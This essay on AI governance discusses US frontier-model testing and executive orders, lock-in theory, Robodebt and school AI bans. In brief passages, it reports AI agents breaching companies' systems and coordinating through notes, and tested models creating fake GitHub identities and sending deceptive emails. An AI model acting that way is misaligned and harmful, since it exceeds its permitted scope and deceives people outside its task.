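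The government therefore had this access four weeks before any order mentioned it. Some of the 40 evaluations may have taken place after release, because the agreements also cover those tests. NIST does not say how many came before release or which companies' models they covered.

Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. A public chatbot refuses many dangerous requests, and a tester who gets a refusal learns little about whether the model could have answered. Someone who stole the model or got around its safeguards would not face those refusals. Ordinary customers don't get these versions, so CAISI could not have done the same testing by buying a subscription. The agreements also allow testing on classified systems, and experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

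### What Executive Order 14409 provides

By early May the White House was preparing to act as a "gatekeeper" for the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The president had started his term by removing limits on AI, and Axios linked the reversal to models such as Anthropic's Mythos.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a system for new models. They had to consult NIST, among others, but the order did not give it a leading role.

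The system starts with a classified process for benchmarking how good a model is at hacking and related tasks. The NSA's director must set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The order itself doesn't define the term or give a number for the threshold.

President Biden's 2023 order on AI used a public threshold, requiring developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Any developer could check that figure, but it was a crude guide to what a model could do. A benchmark measures a dangerous ability more directly, and keeping it secret makes it harder for companies to train their models to do well or badly on it. But a developer then cannot work out in advance whether its model will qualify, and outsiders cannot judge whether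 the threshold is sensible.

Under the voluntary part of the system, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The order sets no minimum, so a company that gave access only three days ahead would still be following it. The period ends when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does.

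Developers and the government choose the trusted partners together, partly to make critical infrastructure more secure. If a bank gets a few weeks' early access to a model that finds software flaws, it can repair its systems before attackers have the same tool. But early access is also commercially valuable, and the order has no criteria for deciding who gets it.

Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. This guarantee is weaker than it looks because it governs only how officials may interpret that section. It does not limit their powers under other laws or prevent informal pressure. Companies could not enforce this or the order's other terms in court, because the order creates no enforceable rights against the government. For example, a developer could not sue under the order if officials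 kept its model for 60 days.

Three days later, Trump signed a separate memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry to give their staff broad access to the most advanced models. So the officials who review new models also work for some of the agencies most eager to use them.

### The abandoned May draft

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the executive order in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after several technology executives objected. He told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it." SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) describes the signed order as narrower than the draft.

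The best-documented change is that the government's preview period fell from 90 days to 30. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called this "a minor win for the tech industry" in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by BGR, the lobbying firm where he works. He thought the order was otherwise much the same as the drafts because the government still sets the standard for a covered model.

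Whether the win was minor depends on what a company feared. OpenAI's recent versions have come out 56 days apart on average, so a 90-day review could have lasted longer than the gap between two models, while a 30-day review takes up about half of it. A company worried mainly about delay got most of what it wanted, but one worried about officials deciding which models need attention got very little. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the firm Skadden, told clients in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

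### The unpublished framework

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, 2026, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The official also did not say which metrics the government would use or how it would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had revealed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems.

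On 4 August officials presented the framework at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. The administration decided not to publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

Most of what outsiders know comes from people familiar with the meeting. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but doesn't clearly define either condition. Officials from several agencies review the model. During the 30 days, it stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the developer's employees reportedly have limited use of it.

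The limit on employees could matter more than it seems, since companies often use a model internally long before they sell it. But models submitted under the framework should reportedly be as close to launch as possible. OpenAI has traced its breach of Hugging Face to early May, when agents testing an unreleased model began leaving one another notes on how to complete their security tasks. A review that starts 30 days before launch would probably come too late to prevent such an incident.

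The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers avoid the review, but some think the exclusion could hurt them because customers may prefer closed models that they regard as government-approved. The exclusion also covers the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most, though the government could hardly review those before release anyway, since their developers have little reason to volunteer.

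Officials have a good reason to keep the benchmark secret, because a published test of hacking ability would help people who want to hack. That reason does not apply to the length of the review, the definition of a covered model or the rules on who sees the results. The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Lawmakers criticised the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy the same week, as Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*. Secrecy also makes it harder for Congress to learn from the scheme, because members cannot copy or improve on terms they have not seen.

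The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a different concern, that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside has both the expertise and the access to catch a mistake. The paper recommends that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The centres don't depend on developers for money, so they would have no stake in what a company wants. But the Pentagon funds several of them and also runs the NSA, so they would be less independent of the government than of industry.

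### The testing centre after the order

About a week after the order, officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried it out. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relies on a Wall Street Journal report, describes a dispute inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see. Senator Budd's office responded to the pause with its *CAISI Letter* (2026), which praised the centre as a trusted resource for leading laboratories and stressed the value of its public comparisons between Chinese and American models.

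The Brennan Center notes that the administration had cut the staff of CISA, the other civilian agency in the scheme, by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. That leaves the NSA as the strongest technical body of the three agencies in charge.

On 29 September Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The order keeps the existing statutory definition for now.

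In November the Associated Press reported a more serious change. Unnamed sources said that officials had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, 2026, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*). The centre had announced a new director in May but had no permanent leader, and it had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*). An informal reporting line makes it easier to interfere when test results are bad for a company the president likes, or good for one he doesn't. It also leaves no public document for Congress or a court to examine. The arrangement may, however, amount to no more than coordination.

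The administration added another voluntary arrangement on 29 September, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called the accord only "a start".

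The accord relies on companies to police themselves, whereas the June order relies on national security officials to look at models first. Public documents don't make clear how the two fit together. Coordinating them is presumably the job of the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in early October. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) lists Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the risk assessment against Anthropic, among the force's four leaders.

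On the day of the accord, Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Bipartisan talks on an AI safety bill had stalled in the Senate, and it was unclear whether senators could introduce one before the November elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

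### The export-control order on Anthropic

In the same month as Executive Order 14409, the government imposed export controls by letter on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access to them. These controls were separate from the Pentagon's ban on Claude.

Export controls restrict what companies may send abroad without a government licence, and carry heavy penalties. The government can impose controls on a single company by letter, with no published proposal or comment period. They suit goods that cross a border better than models used over the internet. Giving a foreign citizen controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. A company that cannot reliably identify its users' nationalities may have to block everyone, which may explain why a control on exports led to a general suspension.

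There is little public information about why the government acted. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, that it was concerned about safety issues at the company. The Congressional Research Service describes the affected model as one with advanced cyber capabilities. Neither account credits the testing centre with finding the problem, although its agreement with Anthropic should have let it look.

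The government later lifted the order, and by July at least one foreign government body, the UK's AI Security Institute, was testing Mythos 5. The episode was short, but it changed what a voluntary request from the same government means. Section 3(c) of the June order prevents officials from using that section to create a licence. It does not stop them from using export law to take a model off the market, as the administration did within weeks of signing the June order.

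| Arrangement | Who decides which models it affects | What outsiders can see | What happens if a company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements with the testing centre (2024 and 2026) | The centre and the company | Announcements, and some reports until June 2026 | No legal penalty |
| Executive Order 14409 and the August framework | The NSA's director, using a classified benchmark | The order, but not the framework or the benchmark | No legal penalty under the order |
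| White House Accord (September 2026) | The companies that signed | A one-page text | No legal penalty |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | The government alone | Press reports about a letter | Civil or criminal penalties |

### A licence in all but name?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the August framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". He expects it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. The framework would amount to licensing only if companies had to wait for the government's approval before releasing a model and faced consequences for going ahead without it.

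There is good evidence that the government could punish laboratories that refuse a review. It is a large customer, it can impose export controls by letter, and in March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. A lawyer advising another laboratory would see that refusing is risky. Customers may add to the pressure if they start to treat a government review as a seal of approval. Smaller developers fear this because only a handful of large companies were present when officials explained the framework.

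The evidence that companies wait for approval is much weaker. There is no public case of the government refusing to let a company release a model under the framework. Anthropic's experience doesn't quite fit the theory either. The company had given the centre access since 2024 and still received the export-control letter, so cooperating did not get it permission to release. Its treatment looks more like ordinary coercion, which the government could have used without any testing scheme.

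The other reading is that voluntary testing gave the government knowledge it could not have gained by waiting for a statute. The House version of Senator Markey's AI Civil Rights Act would require evaluation of some AI systems before they go into use, and the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of the most advanced models in a civilian-led federal framework. Neither had become law when Senate talks stalled in September 2026. If CAISI had waited, it would have missed two years of models and the chance to train its evaluators on them.

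The 40 evaluations are the best support for this reading, because companies handed over models, some without safeguards, before the order existed. British experience also supports it. The UK institute found that Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its July evaluations, such as creating fake identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute had given the models internet access and turned off some safeguards, so the result doesn't show how they behave in ordinary use. It does show that testing can harm outsiders, since the models deceived people who were not part of the experiment. Because the institute disclosed what happened, other governments and developers can now plan for it.

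Since June, the American scheme has produced much less that others can use. NIST said in May that its agreements drive "voluntary product improvements", but its announcement gave no example. Findings that stay classified won't help a committee draft a bill, though they may help the NSA defend its networks. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, uses this argument to support a civilian agency, whose work people can see and question.

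### Evidence that would settle the question

Both readings could be true, as with the FDA, which runs a licensing system and learns a great deal from the applications it receives. The disagreement is over whether the government needed the threat of coercion to learn what it did, and whether companies now feel free to refuse.

Release dates would be the simplest evidence of whether the framework works as a preview or a licence. It works as a preview if companies usually release a model when the 30 days are up, whether or not officials have replied. If companies keep waiting until someone in government tells them to go ahead, it works as a licence, whatever the order provides.

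A refusal would be even more informative. If a leading developer released a model that clearly met the threshold without submitting it, and kept its federal contracts, that would be strong evidence against Thierer's view. If the developer soon received an export-control letter, or lost a contract for reasons that officials struggled to explain, that would suggest he was right. No company is known to have refused, but this proves little, because companies would take part whether they feared punishment or found the reviews useful.

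Testing the claim about knowledge would require comparing the government's findings with the developers' own. The scheme would have proved useful if reviewers regularly found dangers that the companies had missed or played down. If they mostly repeated the companies' results, the government could have learned as much by requiring companies to publish them. An inspector general or a congressional committee with the right clearances could make that comparison without releasing the benchmark. The White House could publish the submission and release dates now without disclosing how the tests work.

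## How a temporary arrangement becomes hard to undo

President Trump could end the federal review of new models by signing an order, and Terrence Woods could take Copilot away from Oregon's agencies with a memo. But people adapt their work to the tools they use, so an arrangement that is formally easy to cancel can be hard to leave. That is why the Pentagon had to offer exemptions when it banned Claude. The idea of lock-in and the simplest account of how it happens both come from economics.

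### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur worked out the standard model in the 1980s. An early version is in Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, a working paper from 1983, and he published the best-known version in 1989. Two technologies, A and B, compete for users who arrive one at a time. What a technology is worth to a user depends partly on the user's own taste and partly on how many people already use it. For a user who prefers A:

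- benefit from A = a + r·n_A
- benefit from B = b + r·n_B

Here a and b are what options A and B would be worth to the user if nobody else used them, n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters, and r is the value each earlier adopter adds. The user prefers A, so a is larger than b, but chooses B once b + r·n_B is larger than a + r·n_A. This happens when B's lead in adopters, n_B − n_A, is larger than (a − b)/r.

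Suppose an office values tool A 10 points more than tool B, and each earlier adopter of a tool adds 0.5 points to its value. The office chooses B once B is more than 20 adopters ahead, because 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20. If each adopter adds only 0.1 points, B needs a lead of more than 100.

Arthur assumed that some users prefer A, others prefer B, and they arrive in random order, so the lead shifts back and forth at random. Eventually it grows so large that from then on everyone chooses the leader, even people who prefer the other technology. If the two groups are equally common and have equally strong preferences, this takes 441 users on average when r is 0.5 and 10,201 when r is 0.1. Cutting r to a fifth therefore delays lock-in about 23-fold, which is a good reason to keep r low while a tool is still on trial.

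Which technology wins depends on who happened to arrive early. Arthur called these accidents "small events", and the Santa Fe Institute's profile of him, *W. Brian Arthur*, stresses that the winner "need not be the best". In another invented example, of a kind Arthur used, A is worth 10 + 0.1n to everyone and B is worth 4 + 0.3n, where n is the number of people already using it. The first user compares 10 with 4 and picks A. So does everyone after that, because A's value keeps rising while B's stays at 4. With 100 users, B would have been worth 34, while A is worth 20. Everyone would gain if they all switched together, but nobody gains by switching alone.

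The model leaves out some things that matter in government. Its users choose once and cannot coordinate, whereas a central office like OMB can order every agency to switch at the same time. It also treats r as fixed, but a buyer can lower it, for instance by requiring a tool to store its data in a format other tools can read.

### What r means in an office

EH.Net's *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, uses railway track as its example. A railway benefits more from its gauge, the distance between the rails, when connecting railways use the same one. With an AI tool, several things play the same role as the connecting railways.

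| What builds up | Why more users make the tool more useful | What it costs to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Trained staff | Colleagues can help each other, and new recruits already know the tool | Retraining, and slower work in the meantime |
| Connected systems | Each link to a database or case system lets the tool do another job | Rebuilding and testing every link |
| Contracts | Large orders bring lower prices and terms that other offices can reuse | A new tender, possible exit fees, and paying for two products during the change |
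| Shared data | Everyone can use records that are in one format | Conversion, and perhaps the loss of older records |
| People whose jobs depend on it | A large user base pays for specialist support | Redundancies or new roles, and opposition from the people affected |

Some of the costs in the last column would fall on an office even if no one else used the tool. Arthur's r does not include these, but they are easy to add. If c is the one-off cost of changing tools, an office that uses B and would prefer A goes back to A only if a + r·n_A − c is larger than b + r·n_B. With the earlier preference of 10 points, r of 0.5 and c of 6, the office now returns to A only if B's lead is below 8.

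Suppose B is 15 adopters ahead. An office choosing for the first time picks A, because B's lead is below 20. An identical office that started on B because of a six-month pilot stays on B, because the lead is above 8. The pilot determined the second office's choice, though no one decided that B was better. That office will leave B only if someone compares the two, and an arrangement like a federal waiver with no end date never forces anyone to do so.

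### Whether persistence is a mistake

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, also economists, objected that people had read too much into stories of lock-in. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), they asked whether markets really stay with products that everybody knows are the wrong choice, and distinguished three meanings of "path dependence".

Sometimes an early choice lasts and does no harm, as when a country drives on the left. This is first-degree path dependence. In second-degree path dependence, people chose sensibly given what they knew but regret the choice because something better turned up, and switching to it now would not be worth the effort and expense. Only third-degree path dependence involves an error that somebody could have corrected, because a better option was known, available and worth switching to.

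According to the abstract of Margolis and Liebowitz's *Path Dependence, Lock-in and History*, the first two kinds of path dependence are common but are not evidence of errors that could be fixed, while the third depends on "highly restrictive and implausible assumptions". Their test case is the victory of VHS over Betamax in home video. VHS tapes recorded for longer, which many buyers cared about more than picture quality, although people often describe the outcome as the defeat of a better product. Margolis and Liebowitz argue more generally that a known, worthwhile improvement is also a business opportunity. If a rival's product is better by more than the cost of switching, the rival can offer to pay part of that cost and still make a profit.

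If Oregon's agencies are still using Copilot in 2030, that alone will not prove the state is stuck with a bad choice. To prove it, someone would have to name an alternative the state knew about, show that its benefits exceeded the retraining, conversion and contract costs, and explain why the state did not switch. A plausible explanation would be that the people who chose the tool were not the ones affected by its faults.

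That last condition is much easier to meet in government. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998), in *Path Dependence*, an entry in a dictionary of law and economics, found no empirical support for claims of locked-in errors in private markets, but added that "in nonmarket contexts less is known". A benefits agency has no competitors, so people it wrongly accuses of fraud cannot take their claims elsewhere. An agency that counts only its own costs can decide to keep a harmful system.

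### Normalisation of deviance

In lock-in, people may want to leave an arrangement but find leaving too expensive. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a different problem, in which people had stopped seeing anything wrong. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in cold weather.

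Engineers had first found damage to such a seal in 1981, although the design did not allow for any. After analysing it, they concluded that the seal still had enough margin and recorded the risk as acceptable. Similar damage on later flights then looked normal, and when one flight came back with worse damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which each exception that passes without visible harm becomes the new baseline.

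Vaughan found that NASA and its contractor mostly followed their procedures, which allowed waivers, rather than knowingly breaking rules. In 1985, after a flight returned with a badly burned seal, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. The manager responsible then waived it for every later flight up to and including Challenger's last.

A run of good outcomes is a weak test of whether an arrangement is safe. *Challenger* was destroyed on the 25th shuttle flight. Even if the chance of disaster had been 1 in 50 on every flight, 24 safe flights in a row would still have been more likely than not (about 62 per cent), so nobody could tell from the record whether the shuttle was fairly safe or very dangerous. With AI in an office, the record can be even less informative because some harm is never reported. If a chief AI officer waives the independent review of a fraud detector and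 nobody complains, the detector may work, or the people it flagged may have given up.

But practice can also move away from a requirement because the requirement was too strict, as it arguably was for job announcements drafted with AI. An organisation can tell this kind of learning from drift if someone compares the latest exception with the original requirement, not with the previous exception, and if people would have noticed any harm the requirement was meant to prevent.

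### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme lasted four years after government lawyers had advised that its method did not fit the law. Its software automated decisions by dividing, comparing and subtracting according to fixed rules, without machine learning, so nobody could blame an opaque model for what went wrong.

The government set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme in August 2022 under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, and it reported in July 2023. The scheme was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits going back to the financial year 2010–11. The law based benefits on a person's fortnightly income, while the tax office had annual figures. The scheme relied heavily on "income averaging", which divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as each fortnight's income.

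Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all, then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other half and correctly reports no income. Averaging her earnings over the year gives A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights, so the system calculates a debt as if she had failed to declare A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. Averaging is reliable only for people whose income hardly changes, and people who move on and off benefits are the least likely to have steady incomes.

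Staff had previously used averaging in a limited way and could ask employers for payroll records. Under the new scheme, recipients had to disprove the computer's figures, sometimes with years-old payslips. The department could also add a penalty, which legally required evidence that the person had failed to report a change in income. According to extracts from the report published by Self-Employed Australia, internal legal advice seems to have assumed that a debt produced by averaging was evidence enough, which Holmes called "an extraordinary assumption".

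Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* traces what officials knew before the scheme began. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, outlined the scheme in a June 2014 minute that did not mention the law as an obstacle. In October it told the Department of Social Services, which was in charge of welfare policy, about the scheme. In November, that department's lawyers advised that averaging "did not accord with legislation". Holmes found no evidence that anyone passed the advice to Human Services at the time. Even so, in January 2015 Human Services sent its minister, Marise Payne, a brief that identified a possible need to change the law.

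The proposal that reached Cabinet stated that no new legislation was needed. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, the social services minister who put it forward, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the position had changed. Morrison rejects that finding. The scheme began as a pilot in 2015, and later budgets expanded it.

According to Holmes's preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), Robodebt went ahead mainly because ministers wanted savings, public servants were eager to provide them, implementation was rushed, and hardly anyone showed interest in whether the scheme was legal. A bill would have slowed it down and required someone to defend averaging in Parliament. SBS's *Legal advice showed the robodebt scheme needed changes to proceed* reports evidence at the inquiry that the department running the scheme never explicitly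 questioned the use of averaging.

Several bodies could have stopped the scheme once it was running. It continued until 2019 despite several inquiries and many Administrative Appeals Tribunal decisions rejecting averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The tribunal's first tier made those decisions and does not publish them. The department did not appeal when it lost, so it avoided a public ruling that would have affected everyone else. Holmes also found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

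Robodebt fits Vaughan's account only in part. Its early history is similar, because a shortcut that staff had used in limited cases became the standard method for hundreds of thousands. But Vaughan's engineers believed the risk was acceptable and could point to flights that had landed safely, while Robodebt's harm was visible in complaints and in the tribunal's decisions. At the Commission, mothers testified about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

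Cost explains more of why the scheme lasted. Each debt it collected counted as a saving, but also added to what the government would have to repay if it admitted that averaging was unlawful. Stopping therefore became more expensive the more the scheme was used, much as in Arthur's model, although the supposed benefit of each new debt went to the budget rather than to other users.

Court cases ended the practice. Deanna Amato, a council worker, challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and in November 2019 the government conceded that averaging alone could not prove the debt. The department stopped raising debts that way, and in May 2020 the government announced refunds. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the settlement of a class action in June 2021, found that the government had asserted unlawful debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751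 million from about 381,000 of them. Under the settlement, the government repaid that money, dropped the rest of the debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025, after the Commission had revealed how much officials knew, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

This was a remediable error by Liebowitz and Margolis's standard. Officials knew from the beginning that they could check actual fortnightly income or ask Parliament to change the law, and either would have cost far less than what followed. The scheme continued because the people who could stop it had reasons not to, and its victims had little power to make them. Arthur's model alone would not predict this outcome, since the obstacle was not that everyone else used averaging.

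*Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, lists among the Commission's main recommendations that new policy proposals must specify whether they need legislative change and include the legal advice. This requirement would have made it harder to lose the November 2014 advice between two departments. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the Commission also wanted a body to monitor automated decisions across government. The Australian Government's *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* accepts all 56 recommendations, some of them only in principle.

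### New York and Los Angeles withdraw AI from students

In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States took generative AI away from students who had been allowed to use it. It was their second change of course. Los Angeles had banned ChatGPT in December 2022, and New York had blocked it the following month (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). By May 2023 New York's chancellor was ready to embrace it, and that August Los Angeles was considering a more permissive policy.

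A period of loosely supervised use followed. In Los Angeles, students aged 13 or over could use approved tools after completing lessons on digital citizenship and reviewing the district's policy, according to K-12 Dive. New York had no central guidance, and products with AI features entered schools through ordinary software purchases. City council member Lincoln Restler said he had received dozens of complaints from parents whose children were learning to read by talking to an AI program.

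New York's school officials first tried to regulate this use instead of stopping it. Draft guidance in March sorted uses into red, yellow and green, and put almost everything students did in yellow, which left the decision to each teacher. Parents objected strongly. Taitt reports in *No AI until high school* that more than half the City Council signed a letter asking for a halt to expanded use, and that in July officials told principals to pause software purchases. Chancellor Kamar Samuels admitted that the draft had "missed the mark".

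The replacement, announced on 2 September, bars students from using generative AI from preschool classes for two-year-olds through eighth grade for the 2026–27 school year. *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2026) puts the number of students affected at nearly 600,000, about two-thirds of enrolment. Up to 50,000 high school students can take part in five pilots with time limits, and a coalition of educators, parents, students and others will publish a report with recommendations. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons. The city makes exceptions for students with disabilities who need assistive technology, for multilingual learners and for career programmes.

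Los Angeles went further, and less formally, with a moratorium on AI use that covers all of its roughly 378,000 students on district devices. School board members learned of it the same day from senior staff at a committee meeting. *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) reports that administrators imposed it on their own authority, in the spirit of the board's June vote to limit screen time. One member, Nick Melvoin, did not object to the policy but expressed "some discomfort" that it had not come from the board.

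### What made the reversal possible

Legally, an informal policy that is easy to adopt without scrutiny is also easy to drop, at least at first. The permission to use AI was a stop-gap, so the officials who had given it could withdraw it without a vote. Bamberger's *NYC parents tell Mayor Mamdani* describes protesters who took a petition with more than 2,200 signatures to City Hall and pointed out that the mayor controls the schools and could order a moratorium. Los Angeles administrators could lift their moratorium in the same way.

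Robodebt's ministers had that power too, so how hard it was to leave must also have mattered. Leaving was easy for the schools because in many products AI was a recent addition to something that worked without it. Ailish Brady, the mayor's education adviser, said the city would turn off the AI in reading software where possible and remove the product otherwise. *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026), a transcript from the New York City Mayor's Office, records Mayor Zohran Mamdani saying that more than 38 products failed the new standards. Teachers still had their textbooks and lesson plans. In the model's terms, c was small, and so was r, since one class gained little from another class's use of an AI tutor.

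The exceptions further reduced the policy's drawbacks. A student with severe cerebral palsy who types with eye-tracking software would lose far more from a strict ban on technology than a classmate who uses a chatbot for essays. By exempting the students who depend most on particular tools, the city avoided serious harm and the strongest argument against its policy.

The people who objected to the practice were also well placed to be heard. Parents see what their children do at school, they vote, and they had organised in both cities. Robodebt notices, by contrast, went to people individually, often when they were short of money, and each person had to contest a separate debt.

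New York also made its policy easier to correct if it proves wrong. Mamdani called the moratorium "by design a finite one-year policy", which the city will extend or amend according to the results. A temporary ban doesn't require officials to admit that allowing AI was a mistake, and no one had to prove harm before it began. Acting without that proof is an advantage if the harm would take years to measure, but if the tools help, some children lose a year of benefiting from them. Mamdani said he had seen no study showing benefits for younger students that wasn't sponsored by AI companies, which is a reason for caution but not evidence that the tools do harm.

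The restrictions could themselves become hard to undo. In 2023 no large group defended the ChatGPT bans, and they disappeared within months. Mills Rodrigo expects organised opposition if either district loosens its policy this time. Some of the New York campaigners want a complete two-year moratorium, with stricter limits in high schools. If the evidence in 2027 favours some classroom uses, officials may find reintroducing AI as awkward as other governments have found withdrawing it.

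### The dispute over Google Search

Generative AI is harder to remove when it is part of a product that schools already depend on. In *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026), Stanford education professor Victor Lee says it is "hard to disentangle", since even predictive text and slide layouts may now use it. Google Search shows AI summaries by default. Los Angeles at first told students not to interact with them, but that is difficult when the summaries appear at the top of the page.

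In August Google said it had turned on its Gemini chatbot for many school students. In early November, after the moratoriums, it announced that it would turn off Gemini and Search by default in schools and let administrators switch on each service separately. *Google's New Rules Hand Schools Hard Choices About AI and Search* (Jiang, 2026) describes the plan as an on/off switch for AI, but schools can't choose Search without AI. Chris Phillips, Google's vice president for education, said the two are "deeply integrated", so a school that bans AI will not have Google Search either. Google says the plan gives schools more control, and that it is changing its AI features to guide students through problems instead of giving quick answers.

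New York could drop an AI reading tutor over a summer, but it cannot drop Google that quickly. *NYC schools' standoff with Google over AI raises prospect of no search* (Gould, 2026) reports that the city's schools have 1.3 million Chromebooks, that teachers set work in Google Classroom, and that students write in Google Docs. Teachers, students and parents all need to be on the same system, and moving them to another would be hard. Kelly Clancy, who campaigns for a total ban on AI in the city's schools, conceded that leaving Google entirely would be "incredibly difficult" and said the company was betting on that.

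The districts have found partial ways out. By 16 November, Los Angeles had disabled the AI summaries on school devices without a formal announcement, probably with a third-party tool, according to ABC News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (2026). Fairfax County in Virginia reportedly built a plug-in that does the same. DuckDuckGo lets users opt out of AI results, and replacing a search engine is much easier than replacing every laptop and shared document. Merod (2026) reported in *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* that pushback from district leaders and policymakers was still growing at the start of December.

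Whether these measures last depends partly on Google, which could change its software to defeat them. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham, argues that the company's policy breaks antitrust law. But a court would probably need years to decide that, and Google plans to make the change early next year. Naveed Hasan, a member of the panel that votes on New York's education contracts, suggested contract terms that require a supplier to get the schools' permission before altering software they have already bought. The city could have negotiated such terms much more easily before it had 1.3 million Chromebooks.

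## When early use produces evidence that rules can use

New York will use the results of its school pilots to decide what follows its one-year policy. Much of the case for using AI before rules exist depends on such results.

Regulators cannot write good rules for a technology that nobody has used, because they do not know where it fails. The designer of a test track for driverless cars can include a child running into the road only if they think of it. Other failures are too rare for any trial to reveal. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 that a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it kills no more often than human drivers. Only a fleet carrying real passengers drives that far. A government that forbids use until this evidence exists will never get it, and if the technology is safer than what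 it replaces, people die in the meantime.

This argument supports use only when it produces facts that someone can act on, and Robodebt ran for years without producing them. American regulators have let companies run driverless cars on public roads for long enough to show what determines whether use produces such facts.

### Permission to drive without a driver

In the United States, the federal government generally regulates vehicles, while the states regulate drivers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for brakes, mirrors, lights and other equipment, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet them. No federal standard covers how well a car drives itself. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, installs its system in cars with steering wheels and pedals, so it needs no federal exemption.

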